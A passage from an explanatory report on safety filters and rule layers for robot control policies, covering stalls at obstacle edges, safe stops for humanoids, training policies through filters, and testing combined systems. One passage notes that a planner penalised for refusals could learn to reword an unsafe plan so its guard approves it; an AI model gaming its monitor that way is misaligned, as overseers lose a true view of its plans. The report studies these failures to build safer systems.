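| 10 cm | 0.60 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.55 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.51 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| 0 | 0.50 m/s | 0 |

The distance to the edge shrinks as 0.1e^(−2t) metres, so after three seconds the hand is a quarter of a millimetre away and has practically stopped. Because the controller keeps commanding 0.5 m/s and the filter keeps cancelling it, the robot meets every safety condition but will never finish its task.

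In this case, a small push frees the hand. When the hand is a short distance y to one side of the line, the command no longer points at the centre, so the correction removes only part of it. At the edge of the circle, the hand slides sideways at about 1.5y per second. A hand 1 cm off the line moves away from it at 1.5 cm/s, and the offset doubles roughly every half second until the hand gets round the circle. Only a hand that starts exactly on the line stays stuck, at what mathematicians call a saddle point, and the slight unsteadiness of a real arm would be enough to free it.

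### Stalls that pull the robot back

A different controller can turn the same stall into a trap. Suppose an engineer wants the hand to keep to the straight line and makes the controller correct sideways errors more strongly. It now commands a forward speed of a times the remaining forward distance, and a sideways speed of b times the offset, back towards the line. Near the stall, the filtered hand moves away from the line at a speed of

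(2.5a − b)y,

where 2.5 is the distance from the stall to the goal (0.5 m) divided by the radius of the circle (0.2 m).

With a = b = 1, this gives 1.5y, as before. With b = 4, it gives −1.5y, so a hand pushed 1 cm to the side returns to the line and stalls again. On this circle, every hand that reaches the edge within 60° of the stall point, which is up to 17 cm to either side of the line, ends up stuck at that point.

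In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove the general pattern for motion in a plane around one obstacle of limited size. All the stalls lie on the obstacle's edge. Except in borderline cases, there is always one more saddle than traps, so at least one stall exists whatever the engineer does. The circle has a single saddle when b = 1, and a trap with two saddles, one 60° away on each side, when b = 4.

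Mestres and colleagues show that adjusting the filter's caution, α, doesn't move or remove a stall, and neither does describing the same safe region with a different barrier function. How quickly the controller would settle at its goal without a filter doesn't determine whether there is a trap. For any pair of settling rates in the plane, they construct one controller with a trap and another with only a saddle. They also give an example with an oddly shaped obstacle where every linear controller that would reach the goal without the filter produces a trap.

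In three dimensions, a robot can keep moving without ever reaching its goal. Mestres and colleagues describe one that circles a spherical obstacle forever, like the robot in Asimov's *Runaround*.

*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) shows that a robot can also get stuck where the edges of two or more forbidden regions meet. If the robot follows velocity commands and uses a plain filter, this happens when the filter's combined pushes away from those regions exactly cancel the command.

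Suppose the cook rests both hands on the counter and the keep-out circles around them overlap, leaving a notch where the circles meet. If the goal is behind the notch, the robot arm moves into the notch and stops. Even with the well-behaved controller from the first example, a 1 cm push to the side doesn't free the arm, because it would have to move away from the goal to slide out.

Designers can often remove the traps, though not every stall. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller that got stuck at a circular obstacle from a whole region of starting points. After they optimised the controller and filter together, every simulated run reached the goal. A harder scene, with five oval obstacles and outer walls, initially had three traps and one harmless stall. Optimisation left some stalls there,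 but no traps.

These proofs and simulations concern simple controllers whose command depends smoothly on position. A VLA's commands also vary at random and change with the images, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. Random variation would probably move an arm away from a saddle, but a trap would pull it back. Stalls may account for some of the failures in the blocked-path experiment, which didn't count stalls separately.

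A stall is easy to detect. If the VLA has commanded more than 0.1 m/s for two seconds and the arm has hardly moved, the rule layer can treat this as a conflict between the rules and the VLA. The system then needs to give the arm a different action.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

PACS treats a motionless arm as safe because an arm with no kinetic energy satisfies all of PACS's limits, even if it has stopped with a fork in someone's mouth. The assumption is more clearly wrong for a legged robot, which can fall if it stops mid-step.

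An immediate power cut, which the standard EN 60204-1 calls a category 0 stop, makes most industrial machines safe but can topple a humanoid, whose safe state is standing upright under the control of its balancing software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch with the standards the "fail-passive gap".

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell to find where certification breaks down. A humanoid carried a small cube between two stations in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. If someone broke the light beam or pressed the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sent a stop command to the robot by radio. The robot was also meant to stand still if the radio link failed.

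Engineers can give a failure rate for everything up to that command. In a comparable Siemens emergency-stop system, the detecting and deciding parts together fail dangerously about six times in a billion hours. A pair of switches then cuts the power, and their failure rate is also known. For this last step, the humanoid relies instead on a balancing policy, which runs on an ordinary onboard computer and has no known failure rate.

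A humanoid's enforced rules therefore depend on a control policy to carry out their most important command, the stop. If a hard shove has already upset the balancing policy, stopping requires a difficult manoeuvre at the worst moment, and the light curtain's low failure rate does not make that manoeuvre more likely to succeed.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* that forcing a robot to stop upright can be worse than a controlled fall, for example during a fast run. They trained a policy for stopping and two neural networks that estimate whether a stop can still succeed. One was trained on the outcomes of earlier stops, and the other on physical signs of danger, namely how low the body is, how far it leans and how fast it moves. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks predict success for several readings in a row. Otherwise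 its joints switch to a damping mode, which softens the fall.

In simulation, the robot received the stop command in 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement, none of which it had trained on. The stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of them. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and dropped somewhere between 2 and 3 m/s.

The networks approved 3.89% of the stops that would fail, and 99.78% of the stops they approved succeeded. If both figures describe the same runs, they imply the networks approved only about two thirds of the stops that would have worked. In the remaining third, the robot would have dropped to the floor unnecessarily. That may be acceptable in an empty warehouse, but not for a humanoid weighing tens of kilos next to a child.

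A second simulated test covered 59 recorded movements, including walking, dancing, fighting and running. Long and colleagues ordered the stop near the most dangerous moment of each movement, ten times per movement. When the danger network's highest reading had been 0.6 or lower, 9 of 510 stops failed. When it had been above 1.0, all 30 failed. A robot could therefore use the reading to detect that a stop is likely to fail before anyone presses the button.

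*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) builds on this idea of advance warning. Nobody can predict when a stop command will come, so the robot should always remain in a state from which its fallback controller can bring it to a stable position. The paper calls these states the safe-stoppable envelope. Staying within the envelope restricts ordinary behaviour. A humanoid in a kitchen would have to walk slowly enough that it could stop at any step, even if its policy could walk faster without falling.

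A learned monitor can only estimate where the envelope ends. Ding and colleagues note that the estimate gives a level of confidence, not a guarantee that an inspector could certify.

### Stopping with a hot pan in the gripper

The kitchen arm can't fall over because it is fixed to the counter, but where it stops still matters. Suppose the cook's forearm is resting on the counter under the pan's path. A pan 25 cm wide is at least partly above a forearm 10 cm wide for 35 cm of its journey, which takes 0.7 seconds at 0.5 m/s. A stop command during that time would leave hot oil over the cook's arm. The cook may not be able to pull away, for instance if the stop came because a hand was caught.

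None of the experiments described here measured how often this happens, but the danger follows from the geometry. The EU's rule that an emergency stop must create no new risks already covers this danger, at least for machines under the Machinery Regulation.

One possible remedy is to extend the safe-stoppable envelope. Before each step, the checker in PACS tests whether the arm could stop without hitting anyone. It could also test whether the pan would come to rest above someone. If so, the arm would have to wait before crossing, or take a path along the back of the counter, where nobody leans. This check might not protect a cook who reached under a pan that was already moving, so the arm would also need a way to continue to a safe place after a stop command.

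### When breaking the rule might save someone

Suppose the rule layer limits the arm to 0.5 m/s near people, and Sam has climbed onto the counter and is slipping off the edge. Moving faster might catch him, and a policy with good judgement might try. The rule layer would slow the arm to the limit, and Sam would hit the floor.

The argument for an exception is that the limit exists to protect people, and applying it here protects nobody. Whoever wrote the rule was thinking of an arm swinging into a bystander, not of a falling child. People also regularly accept a smaller injury to prevent a larger one, as with the chest compressions mentioned earlier.

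The case is weaker than it sounds. Sam would fall from a 0.9 m counter to the floor in 0.43 seconds. In that time, the arm could move 21 cm at 0.5 m/s, or 86 cm at 2 m/s if it reacted instantly and needed no time to speed up. But an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg moving at 2 m/s carries 4 joules, about 15 times the limit that Römer and colleagues used for contact with a free hand, so it might hurt Sam more than the fall would.

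False alarms are a larger problem. Suppose a fast catch would help once in 10,000 hours of operation, and the policy recognises 90% of such cases. Suppose it also mistakes something harmless, such as Sam jumping down on purpose, for an emergency once every 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the arm would make an average of 0.9 useful rescues and 100 needless lunges, so fewer than 1% of its exceptions to the rule would be justified.

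Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. If a rescue prevents harm B and a needless lunge causes harm C on average, the exception is worth having when the justified share is above

C / (B + C).

With B fifty times as large as C, the threshold is about 2%, so the fixed rule is better. If false alarms fell to one every 250 hours, the justified share would be 2.2% and the exception would be slightly better. These numbers are invented, and no study described here provides real ones, but they show that the answer could change as perception improves.

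Until someone has measured them, the fixed rule is the better default, because training data contain very few such emergencies and anyone who wanted the arm to move fast could shout that Sam was falling. A robot that fails to catch a child also leaves him no worse off than if the kitchen had no robot, whereas one that strikes him has caused the injury.

That last argument doesn't work when the robot created the danger. If the pan is slipping from its grip, the arm is already responsible for what happens to the oil. An exception to the speed limit is much easier to defend in this case, and gripper sensors can detect the slip without any judgement about what people are doing.

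### Ranked rules, handovers and fallbacks

One way to allow exceptions is to make some limits softer than others. Reis and colleagues analyse a common type of controller that does this for progress towards the goal. Its safety limits are absolute, but it may fall short on progress by an amount δ if it pays a penalty of pδ². An engineer could treat the speed limit in the same way and keep the minimum distance to people absolute. The filter would then choose the speed u that minimises

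(u − u₀)² + p(u − 0.5)²

whenever the policy asks for a speed u₀ above 0.5 m/s. With p = 9, a policy that asks for 1 m/s gets 0.55 m/s.

A soft limit lets the arm reach 0.55 m/s whether a child is falling or the cook is waiting for the salt. It allows a small excess for every request but not enough speed in an emergency. An explicit higher-ranking rule with a measurable trigger works better. For example, if the gripper's sensors detect slipping, the arm may exceed 0.5 m/s for half a second, provided that it moves away from everyone. The policy can suggest the movement, but it can't authorize the higher speed without that sensor reading.

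Handing the decision to a person works when the conflict can wait. For example, an arm stuck behind a mixing bowl can ask the cook to move the bowl, and an arm in a narrow gap between two hands can ask for more room. The robot has no time to ask during a fall that lasts 0.43 seconds.

A similar question is when the robot may move again after it stops. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, a person has to clear the area and confirm on a screen first, because machine-safety standards forbid an automatic restart after an emergency stop. But PACS lets the arm speed up again as soon as the person has moved away. A kitchen arm that required confirmation after every approach would interrupt the cook dozens of times per meal, and the cook would soon confirm without looking. It makes more sense to require confirmation only after someone presses the stop button or the system detects a fault.

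For most conflicts, the engineer needs to choose a fallback for the task in advance, and stopping is the right choice less often than it seems.

| What the arm is doing | Fallback when it can't continue |
|---|---|
| Moving with an empty gripper | Stop at once. |
| Carrying a hot pan | Keep it level and put it on the nearest clear, heatproof spot. |
| Holding a knife | Lower the blade, turn it away from people and hold still. |
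| Pouring from a kettle | Tilt the kettle upright, then stop. |
| Wiping a child's face | Reduce the pressure and draw back slowly. |
| Feeding someone with a fork | Withdraw the fork along the line it came in on. |

Conventional software should carry out these fallback movements, because the VLA may be the part that has failed. The safety filter should stay on during them, since the cook may be in the way of the fallback too. The system must also check that a fallback is available before the arm starts moving. For example, the arm shouldn't pick up a hot pan if there is no clear spot within reach to put it down.

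## Training the policy to work under its rules

Training can prevent many of the conflicts that force an arm to use a fallback. It can teach the policy to propose movements the filter will accept, or to carry on from wherever a correction leaves it. A developer has four main choices:

- Add the filter only when the robot goes into use, so that the policy meets corrections for the first time at work.
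- Keep the filter on during reinforcement learning, so that corrections become part of what the policy learns from.
- Take reward away for each correction, so that the policy needs fewer of them.
- Widen the demonstrations, so that a policy trained by imitation has seen more of the places where a correction could leave it.

A developer can combine the last three approaches. PACS brakes the arm along its planned path, which avoids much of the problem without retraining, but it can't steer the arm around an obstacle such as a mixing bowl.

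### Proposed and executed actions

When reinforcement learning runs with the filter on, each step involves two actions, the one the policy proposed and the one the robot executed. Suppose the robot's hand is again 10 cm from the edge of a keep-out circle, where the filter allows it to approach at 0.2 m/s. Proposals to approach at 0.3, 0.5 and 1 m/s all result in movement at 0.2 m/s and earn the same reward. If the training data record only the proposals, the policy learns that proposing 1 m/s is as good as proposing 0.2 m/s.

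Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) call this problem action aliasing in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They used a safety filter while training teams of three simulated robots to cross paths among obstacles. After the filter was removed, robots trained with an algorithm that learns the value of proposed actions collided in 98.3% of episodes, compared with 8.0% for robots trained with an algorithm that learns only from executed actions. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so aliasing may not explain the whole gap.

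Recording the executed action doesn't suit every algorithm, however. On-policy algorithms learn only from actions the current policy chose. They make a successful action more likely by comparing its probability before and after an update, and that comparison is meaningless if the filter chose the action. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) therefore say in *Safety Filtering While Training* that on-policy training must record the action the policy proposed. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions the policy didn't choose, so they can use the executed one.

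*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) tested four ways of recording actions for training, using a simulated drone that had to hold its position. The options were to store the proposal, the proposal with a penalty whenever the filter intervened, the executed action, or both. Storing the proposal with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, averaged over five learning algorithms. Storing the executed action helped when the filter picked the nearest safe action, but hurt when it substituted a random safe one. These results suggest that the training data needs to reflect the correction in some form, and that a penalty can be enough.

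### CBF-RL

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, train with both a barrier filter and a penalty. The filter uses the same formula as the single-limit filter described earlier. If u₀ is the velocity the policy proposes, u the velocity after filtering and n the direction away from the obstacle, the extra reward is

min(n · u₀ + αh, 0) + e^(−|u₀ − u|²/σ²) − 1.

The first part measures how far the proposal exceeds the speed limit. The second measures the size of the correction and levels off at −1. A proposal that the filter would not change receives no penalty.

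In the example above, a proposal to approach at 0.5 m/s exceeds the limit by 0.3 m/s, so the first part is −0.3. With σ = 0.5, a correction of 0.3 m/s makes the second part about −0.3, for a total of −0.6. Yang and colleagues multiplied this reward by 100 in their navigation task, which would give −60. A step straight towards the goal at full speed earned 20, so proposing an action that the filter had to correct by this much would lose more reward than the step could earn.

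In that task, a simulated robot moved on a flat floor, with its start, goal and obstacles placed at random. Yang and colleagues trained four policies and tested them in 1,000 new environments. The figures are the shares of runs in which the robot reached its goal.

| Used in training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and extra reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
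| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Extra reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the extra reward made no visible difference. Without the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than the policy trained with neither the filter nor the extra reward. The filter had handled avoidance during training, which gave the policy little incentive to learn it.

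The extra reward accounts for nearly all of the policy's ability to work without a filter. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be chance in 1,000 tests. Filtering during training also prevented collisions while the policy was learning, made learning faster, and may have made the policy more robust. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the policy trained with both the reward and the filter succeeded in 91.7% of runs without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the reward alone.

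Removing the filter raised even the best policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. That rate is too high for an arm carrying hot oil, though it is tolerable for a simulated robot that brushes a wall.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the real robot with no filter. In one task, the robot used a depth camera to locate obstacles, which the software treated as cylinders. When an operator's command would have sent the robot into an obstacle, it changed its velocity and went round. In the other task, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the next stair. The robot could not see the stairs and had to sense them through its joints, yet it climbed steps 30 cm high. With a policy trained without the barrier terms, the robot caught its feet on the steps.

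The paper gives no trial counts for the humanoid, so these runs show that the method can work on real hardware but not how often it fails. They also don't measure how much keeping a filter would have helped the robot. Yang and colleagues left it out partly because noisy estimates of the robot's position and limited onboard computing make a filter hard to run on a humanoid.

### Dependence on the filter

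Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, found the same dependence on a real wheeled robot. A policy trained with a filter alone reached its goal from every starting position while the filter was on, but drove straight through the obstacle when the filter was off. This happened because the policy's estimates of future reward were high even for positions inside the obstacle, as long as the robot faced the goal.

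Dependence matters even if nobody plans to remove the filter, because filters fail. The kitchen arm's filter can't protect a hand that its cameras don't see. Suppose the filter is out of action in one run in 20, and apply the success rates from CBF-RL. The policy trained with both filter and reward would fail in

0.95 × 1.0% + 0.05 × 7.3% ≈ 1.3%

of runs. For the policy trained with the filter alone, the figure is

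0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 61.3% ≈ 4.2%.

The two policies look identical when the filter is working. The difference appears only when the filter is missing, which is when a second layer of protection is supposed to help.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues showed with a simulated drone that the size of the correction penalty controls how much the policy depends on the filter. The drone had to fly a figure of eight inside a box slightly too small for the path, so the filter had to act near the edges. The score, at most 250, measures how closely the drone followed the path and does not count safety violations.

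| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a light penalty, the drone flew well with the filter but could barely fly without it. With a penalty weight of 10, the average score held up when the filter was removed, though results varied widely between runs. At 100, the policy became cautious and followed the path less closely.

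Without the filter, even policies that scored well flew unsafely. Every policy broke the limits, although those trained with larger penalties did so less often. No policy broke the limits with the filter on.

Training with the filter also reduced chattering, the jerky motion that results when the filter repeatedly corrects a policy that keeps pushing against a limit. In five flights per policy on a real drone, the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 for a policy trained without it. Adding a penalty for violations to ordinary training raised the score to 311.7, so training with the filter was not needed for much of the gain. Chattering would be a particular problem for the kitchen arm, since a pan that shakes at the edge of a keep-out region can spill.

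### Teaching a policy to do without its filter

Some developers want to remove the filter. ShieldVLA runs without one after training. Gadipudi and colleagues work with teams of robots, where a filter needs every robot's position and has to handle every pair. A single arm doesn't have this problem, but for 20 robots the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for each robot's own policy.

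Guerrier and colleagues removed the filter gradually. Early in training, the robot mostly executed the filter's correction when it was near the obstacle, but the correction's share then fell steadily to zero. The resulting policy reached the goal and avoided the obstacle without the filter, and when it did hit the obstacle, it could back out and continue. It learned this partly by colliding in simulation as the filter's influence decreased, so the method is unsuitable for training on a real arm with a hot pan.

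In the same study, a policy trained with a correction penalty but no filter learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle, compared with the 91.9% success in CBF-RL. One likely reason is that CBF-RL also rewarded each step of progress, while this robot earned a reward only at the goal. With little reward to offset it, the penalty would mainly discourage the robot from moving.

Gadipudi and colleagues instead trained the policy to imitate the filter. A policy trained behind a filter rarely encounters near-collisions, because the filter prevents them. Their method therefore generates artificial situations in which robots are close to obstacles or each other and moving towards them, so no robot has to act them out. It computes the filter's action in each situation and trains the policy to produce the same action.

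They also prove how much an imperfect copy can cost. Suppose the policy never exceeds the filter's limit on approach speed by more than ν. For a robot that follows velocity commands exactly and starts in the safe set, the margin then never falls below

−ν/α.

With α = 2 per second and an excess of at most ν = 0.04 m/s, the robot's hand could end up as much as 2 cm inside the keep-out circle, however long it worked. An extra 2 cm of clearance would make up for that. But ν is hard to know, because training measures the excess only in the situations it samples. The policy could exceed the limit by more in a situation that nobody thought to invent.

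In simulation, policies trained this way had no collisions in 1,800 episodes when each robot sensed only its surroundings. On real hardware, up to five small drones flew together without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights they all reached their goals without contact.

In the same paper, Gadipudi and colleagues retested CBF-RL. A single robot trained with it collided in at most 4% of episodes, but three robots that needed time to speed up and brake collided in 23% to 67%. In the crowded setting where filter-only training had led to a 98.3% collision rate, adding the CBF-RL reward cut the rate to 44.0%, but the share of robots reaching their goals fell from 100% to 11.4%. They explain that the reward penalises getting close to anything, and every route through a crowd passes close to something. They rebuilt CBF-RL on an off-policy algorithm, whereas the original is on-policy, so the original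 might do better. The warning still applies to a kitchen robot, because almost every useful movement takes its arm near the cook or the cook's things.

### Policies that cooperate with their filter

CBF-RL and the drone study leave open whether training with the filter produces a more capable robot than adding it afterwards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Turning Safety into Competence*. Their four-legged robots play a game in which an attacker tries to reach a line and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

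Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the players with this filter on and kept it on in matches. The reward contained no safety term and no penalty for being corrected by the filter, so the policy could learn about the filter only through its effect on the game. Wu and colleagues describe the result as learning to "cooperate with the filter".

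For comparison, they trained policies with other safety methods and tested each both without the filter and with it added at the end. One of these methods was the adjustable penalty that SafeVLA also uses. Another simply ended a training game at the first violation. These are some of the simulated results:

| Training method | Filter in matches | Matches won | Matches with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
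| Filter on throughout | Yes | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Adjustable penalty | No | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Adjustable penalty | Yes | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| Game ends at a violation | No | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Game ends at a violation | Yes | 46.0% | 69.1% |

Adding the filter late made the policy with the adjustable penalty somewhat safer but also made it lose more matches. As for the policy whose training games ended at a violation, the filter lowered its win rate by 22 points and did not make it safer. Wu and colleagues say that such policies keep proposing unsafe actions in some situations, so the filter interrupts them constantly.

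In a second game, in which both robots attack, adding the filter only after training was slightly safer. The policy trained with the adjustable penalty and filtered afterwards avoided violations in 91.5% of matches, compared with 90.0% for the policy trained with the filter. But it won only 44.6% of its matches, compared with 76.5%. This is a strong reason to train the policy with the filter before deploying the robot.

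A real robot also played ten rounds in each role against a person who ran at more than 2 m/s. It scored in seven rounds as attacker and stopped the person from scoring in seven as defender, with three safety violations in the 20 rounds. The rival policies played without the filter, so these rounds don't separate the effect of training with the filter from the effect of using it during play.

The violations show that this filter, which consists of learned networks, does not guarantee safety. Wu and colleagues do prove that a perfect filter, one that blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones, does not disadvantage a player against opponents who also play safely, because every safe strategy remains available. A filter that also blocks safe actions removes some good strategies, and training cannot recover them.

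*FAITH* (2026) likewise trains the task policy through a filter, with no safety term in the reward. It argues that one policy then no longer has to balance safety against the task. The policy could come to depend on the filter, as the filter-only policy in CBF-RL did, so a robot trained this way needs a filter that keeps working.

### More varied demonstrations

A developer can also prepare a VLA for a filter by changing its demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. *Intervention-Robust VLA*, the source of the blocked-path experiment in the previous section, tested this on the same real arm. Each policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations of a task and 150 additional ones, and the policies differed only in what those 150 contained.

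In the ordinary version, the person guiding the arm always took the direct route. In a second version, the person took curved routes or swung out to the left or right, with no obstacle on the table. In a third, an obstacle blocked the way, and the person went over it or round either side. Nobody ran the filter while recording or training. These are the rates of safe success with the filter on and an obstacle in the path:

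| VLA and task | Direct routes | Varied routes, no obstacle | Routes round an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, closing a drawer | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, closing a drawer | 40% | 70% | 90% |

In the paper's headline result, safe success rose from 0% to as much as 90%. The 0% is for policies without a filter, so this rise combines the effects of the filter and the new demonstrations. The fair comparison is with direct routes under the same filter, where safe success rose from between 5% and 40% to between 65% and 90%. Each figure comes from 20 runs, which is enough to establish the gain for π0.5, but the smallest gain for GR00T N1.5, from 8 safe successes to 14, could be partly chance.

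The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, the two varied versions still gave π0.5 a safe success rate of 50% to 60% on the sponge task. Success also rose when the same number of demonstrations covered more ways round the obstacle. With obstacles of new sizes and types and in new places, the varied versions beat direct routes by at least 20 percentage points in every case.

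Some of the benefit carried over from one task to another. A π0.5 policy trained on direct routes for the drawer and varied routes for the sponge closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, up from 5%. If this holds more widely, the kitchen arm wouldn't need a full set of detours for every task. Demonstrators could carry a cold pan to the trivet by several routes, and the arm might then cope better when the filter pushes it off course while it carries a plate.

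The new demonstrations taught the policy to finish the task from more places, but it still needed the filter to avoid obstacles. When the researchers switched the filter off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied routes and 65% after training on routes round an obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, π0.5 avoided collisions in every run.

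### AI feedback and semantic rules

All these experiments use rules about geometry or motion, such as distances, speeds and angles. The rewards are hand-written formulas, and the demonstrations come from people. None of the studies trained a policy on an AI judge's scores while a filter was active, and none tested a rule about what objects mean. It is therefore unclear whether the results carry over to those cases, and there are reasons to doubt it.

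Action aliasing also occurs when an AI judge watches video, because the judge sees only what the robot executed. If the filter turns a lunge towards the cook into a gentle approach, the judge will score the gentle approach, and training will reward the policy for proposing the lunge. A developer could subtract a correction penalty from the judge's score or show the judge the proposed movement alongside the real one.

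A filter would also prevent most of the dangerous runs that a safety judge needs as examples. ShieldVLA's judge and critic both depend on such runs. Invented near-collisions, like those Gadipudi and colleagues use, might replace them for hazards that depend on distance. For semantic hazards, someone would have to invent scenes, such as a child reaching for a skewer, and the judge would have to assess them correctly.

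Penalizing interventions is riskier with a guard than with a filter. If a filter knows exactly where everything is, a policy can avoid correction only by proposing a permitted movement. But a guard that reads plans can misjudge them, so a planner that loses reward for each refusal can improve either by no longer planning to give Sam the knife or by describing the same plan in words the guard accepts. A developer who trains a planner against its guard should therefore base the reward on what would happen in the kitchen, not just on whether the guard approves the plan.

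## Testing the combined system

After training a safer policy and adding a rule layer, an engineer still has to find out whether the two together are safer than either alone. A good result from the finished robot doesn't show this, because the policy or the rule layer alone might have produced it.

### Four versions of the same robot

The clearest test compares an ordinary policy and a safety-trained one, each with the rule layer off and on. All four versions should attempt the same tasks from the same starting positions, so that none gets an easier set.

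In this invented example, each version of the kitchen arm attempts 1,000 simulated tasks, and the engineer counts the tasks in which something unsafe happens.

| Policy | Rule layer off | Rule layer on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 10 |
| Safety-trained | 20 | ? |

The layer catches 95% of the ordinary policy's unsafe proposals. The safety-trained policy proposes something unsafe in only 2% of tasks. If the layer also catches 95% of those proposals, harm gets through in 1 in 1,000 tasks. If it catches only 60%, harm gets through in 8 in 1,000. Results from the other three versions can't show what share it will catch, so the engineer has to test the fourth version, which combines the safety-trained policy with the layer.

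If the misses of the two halves are independent, the missing number should be about

20 × 10 / 200 = 1.

A clearly higher count means the combined system's two parts tend to miss the same cases. With 8 failures, the combined system is still the safest of the four versions, but only slightly safer than the ordinary policy with the layer.

Published experiments rarely include all four versions. The CBF-RL comparison, for example, didn't report how the ordinary policy performed with the filter on. *CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) tested several combinations on a real two-armed robot. A learned model estimated the risk that the arms would hit each other or an object they held, and a gate blocked risky movements. The team then added recovery movements, and later retrained the policy to prefer low-risk movements. Each version made 150 attempts over five tasks.

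| Version | Attempts with a collision | Tasks completed | Steps blocked | Blocked runs that recovered and finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 62% | 40% | – | – |
| Gate | 42% | 46% | 17% | 31% |
| Gate and recovery | 34% | 50% | 14% | 68% |
| Gate, recovery and retrained policy | 29% | 53% | 13% | 70% |
| The same, with predicted distance and time to collision | 25% | 56% | 10% | 82% |

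The gate clearly reduced collisions. The retraining may have helped too, but with 150 attempts per version, the drop from 34% to 29% could easily be due to chance. The team never ran the retrained policy without the gate, so nobody can tell what effect the retraining had on its own or whether the gate still caught the same share of mistakes.

### What to measure

Safe success is the best single measure, but it doesn't show why a robot scores poorly, so the engineer also needs to count violations, interventions, needless stops and recoveries.

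Testers should count safety violations in every run, including those where the robot fails its task. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) reports that a considerable share of failed runs also included safety violations. A robot arm that spills oil and then drops the pan has done worse than one that never picked it up. Testers should also record how severe each violation is.

The rate of intervention is easy to misinterpret. It can fall because the policy has become safer or because the layer no longer detects danger, and it can rise because of the layer's own settings. The gate in *CoFreeVLA* blocked movement when the estimated risk rose above 0.85 and allowed it again only when the risk fell below 0.30. Without that gap between the two thresholds, the share of blocked steps rose from 10% to 22%, while collisions hardly changed.

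To identify needless stops, the engineer must know what would have happened without the layer. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, show how to find this out in simulation. They let a simulated car drive without its safety monitor, recorded every action, and then replayed the same drive with the monitor watching. Any alert in a drive that didn't end in a crash was a false alarm. In drives that did end in a crash, they let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds, because an early false alarm would have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the hazard.

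A replay can't show how a policy behaves after a correction, so the engineer needs full runs with the layer on and should count how often the robot finishes safely after an intervention. *CoFreeVLA* describes a run in which the gate wrongly flagged the close movements needed to take the cap off a pen as a coming collision, and the robot backed away and never finished. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), a checker that rejected plans without explaining the problem let no hazardous action through, but the planner abandoned 33% of the tasks it could have solved.

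*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, 2022) groups such measures into the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and how much the monitor disrupts the system's normal work. In the invented example, the layer prevents 190 unsafe outcomes for the ordinary policy and lets 10 through. If it lets 8 through for the trained policy, it prevents only 12. Reporting only the number prevented would make the layer look much more useful with the worse policy.

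### Why both halves miss the same cases

The layer's catch rate can fall to 60% without the layer getting worse. Suppose the ordinary policy's 200 unsafe proposals include 190 that the layer can detect, such as swinging a pan towards a visible hand, and 10 that it can't, such as reaching for a jar with a frayed oven glove lying against the hob. Safety training might remove 178 of the first kind and only 2 of the second. The layer can still detect the same kinds of proposal as before, but it misses 8 of the remaining 20.

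This is likely whenever the two halves are built from the same material. If an engineer writes one list of hazards and uses it for both the training rubric and the guard, a hazard missing from the list is missing from both. *CoFreeVLA* uses one risk estimator to block movements and to retrain the policy, so the retraining teaches the policy to avoid only the collisions that the estimator can detect.

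The trained policy and the filter that enforces the rules can also share equipment. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that monitors, planners and recovery systems may depend on the same sensors, internal representations or clocks, and so fail together. If steam covers the kitchen arm's only camera, neither the policy nor the filter can detect the cook's hand.

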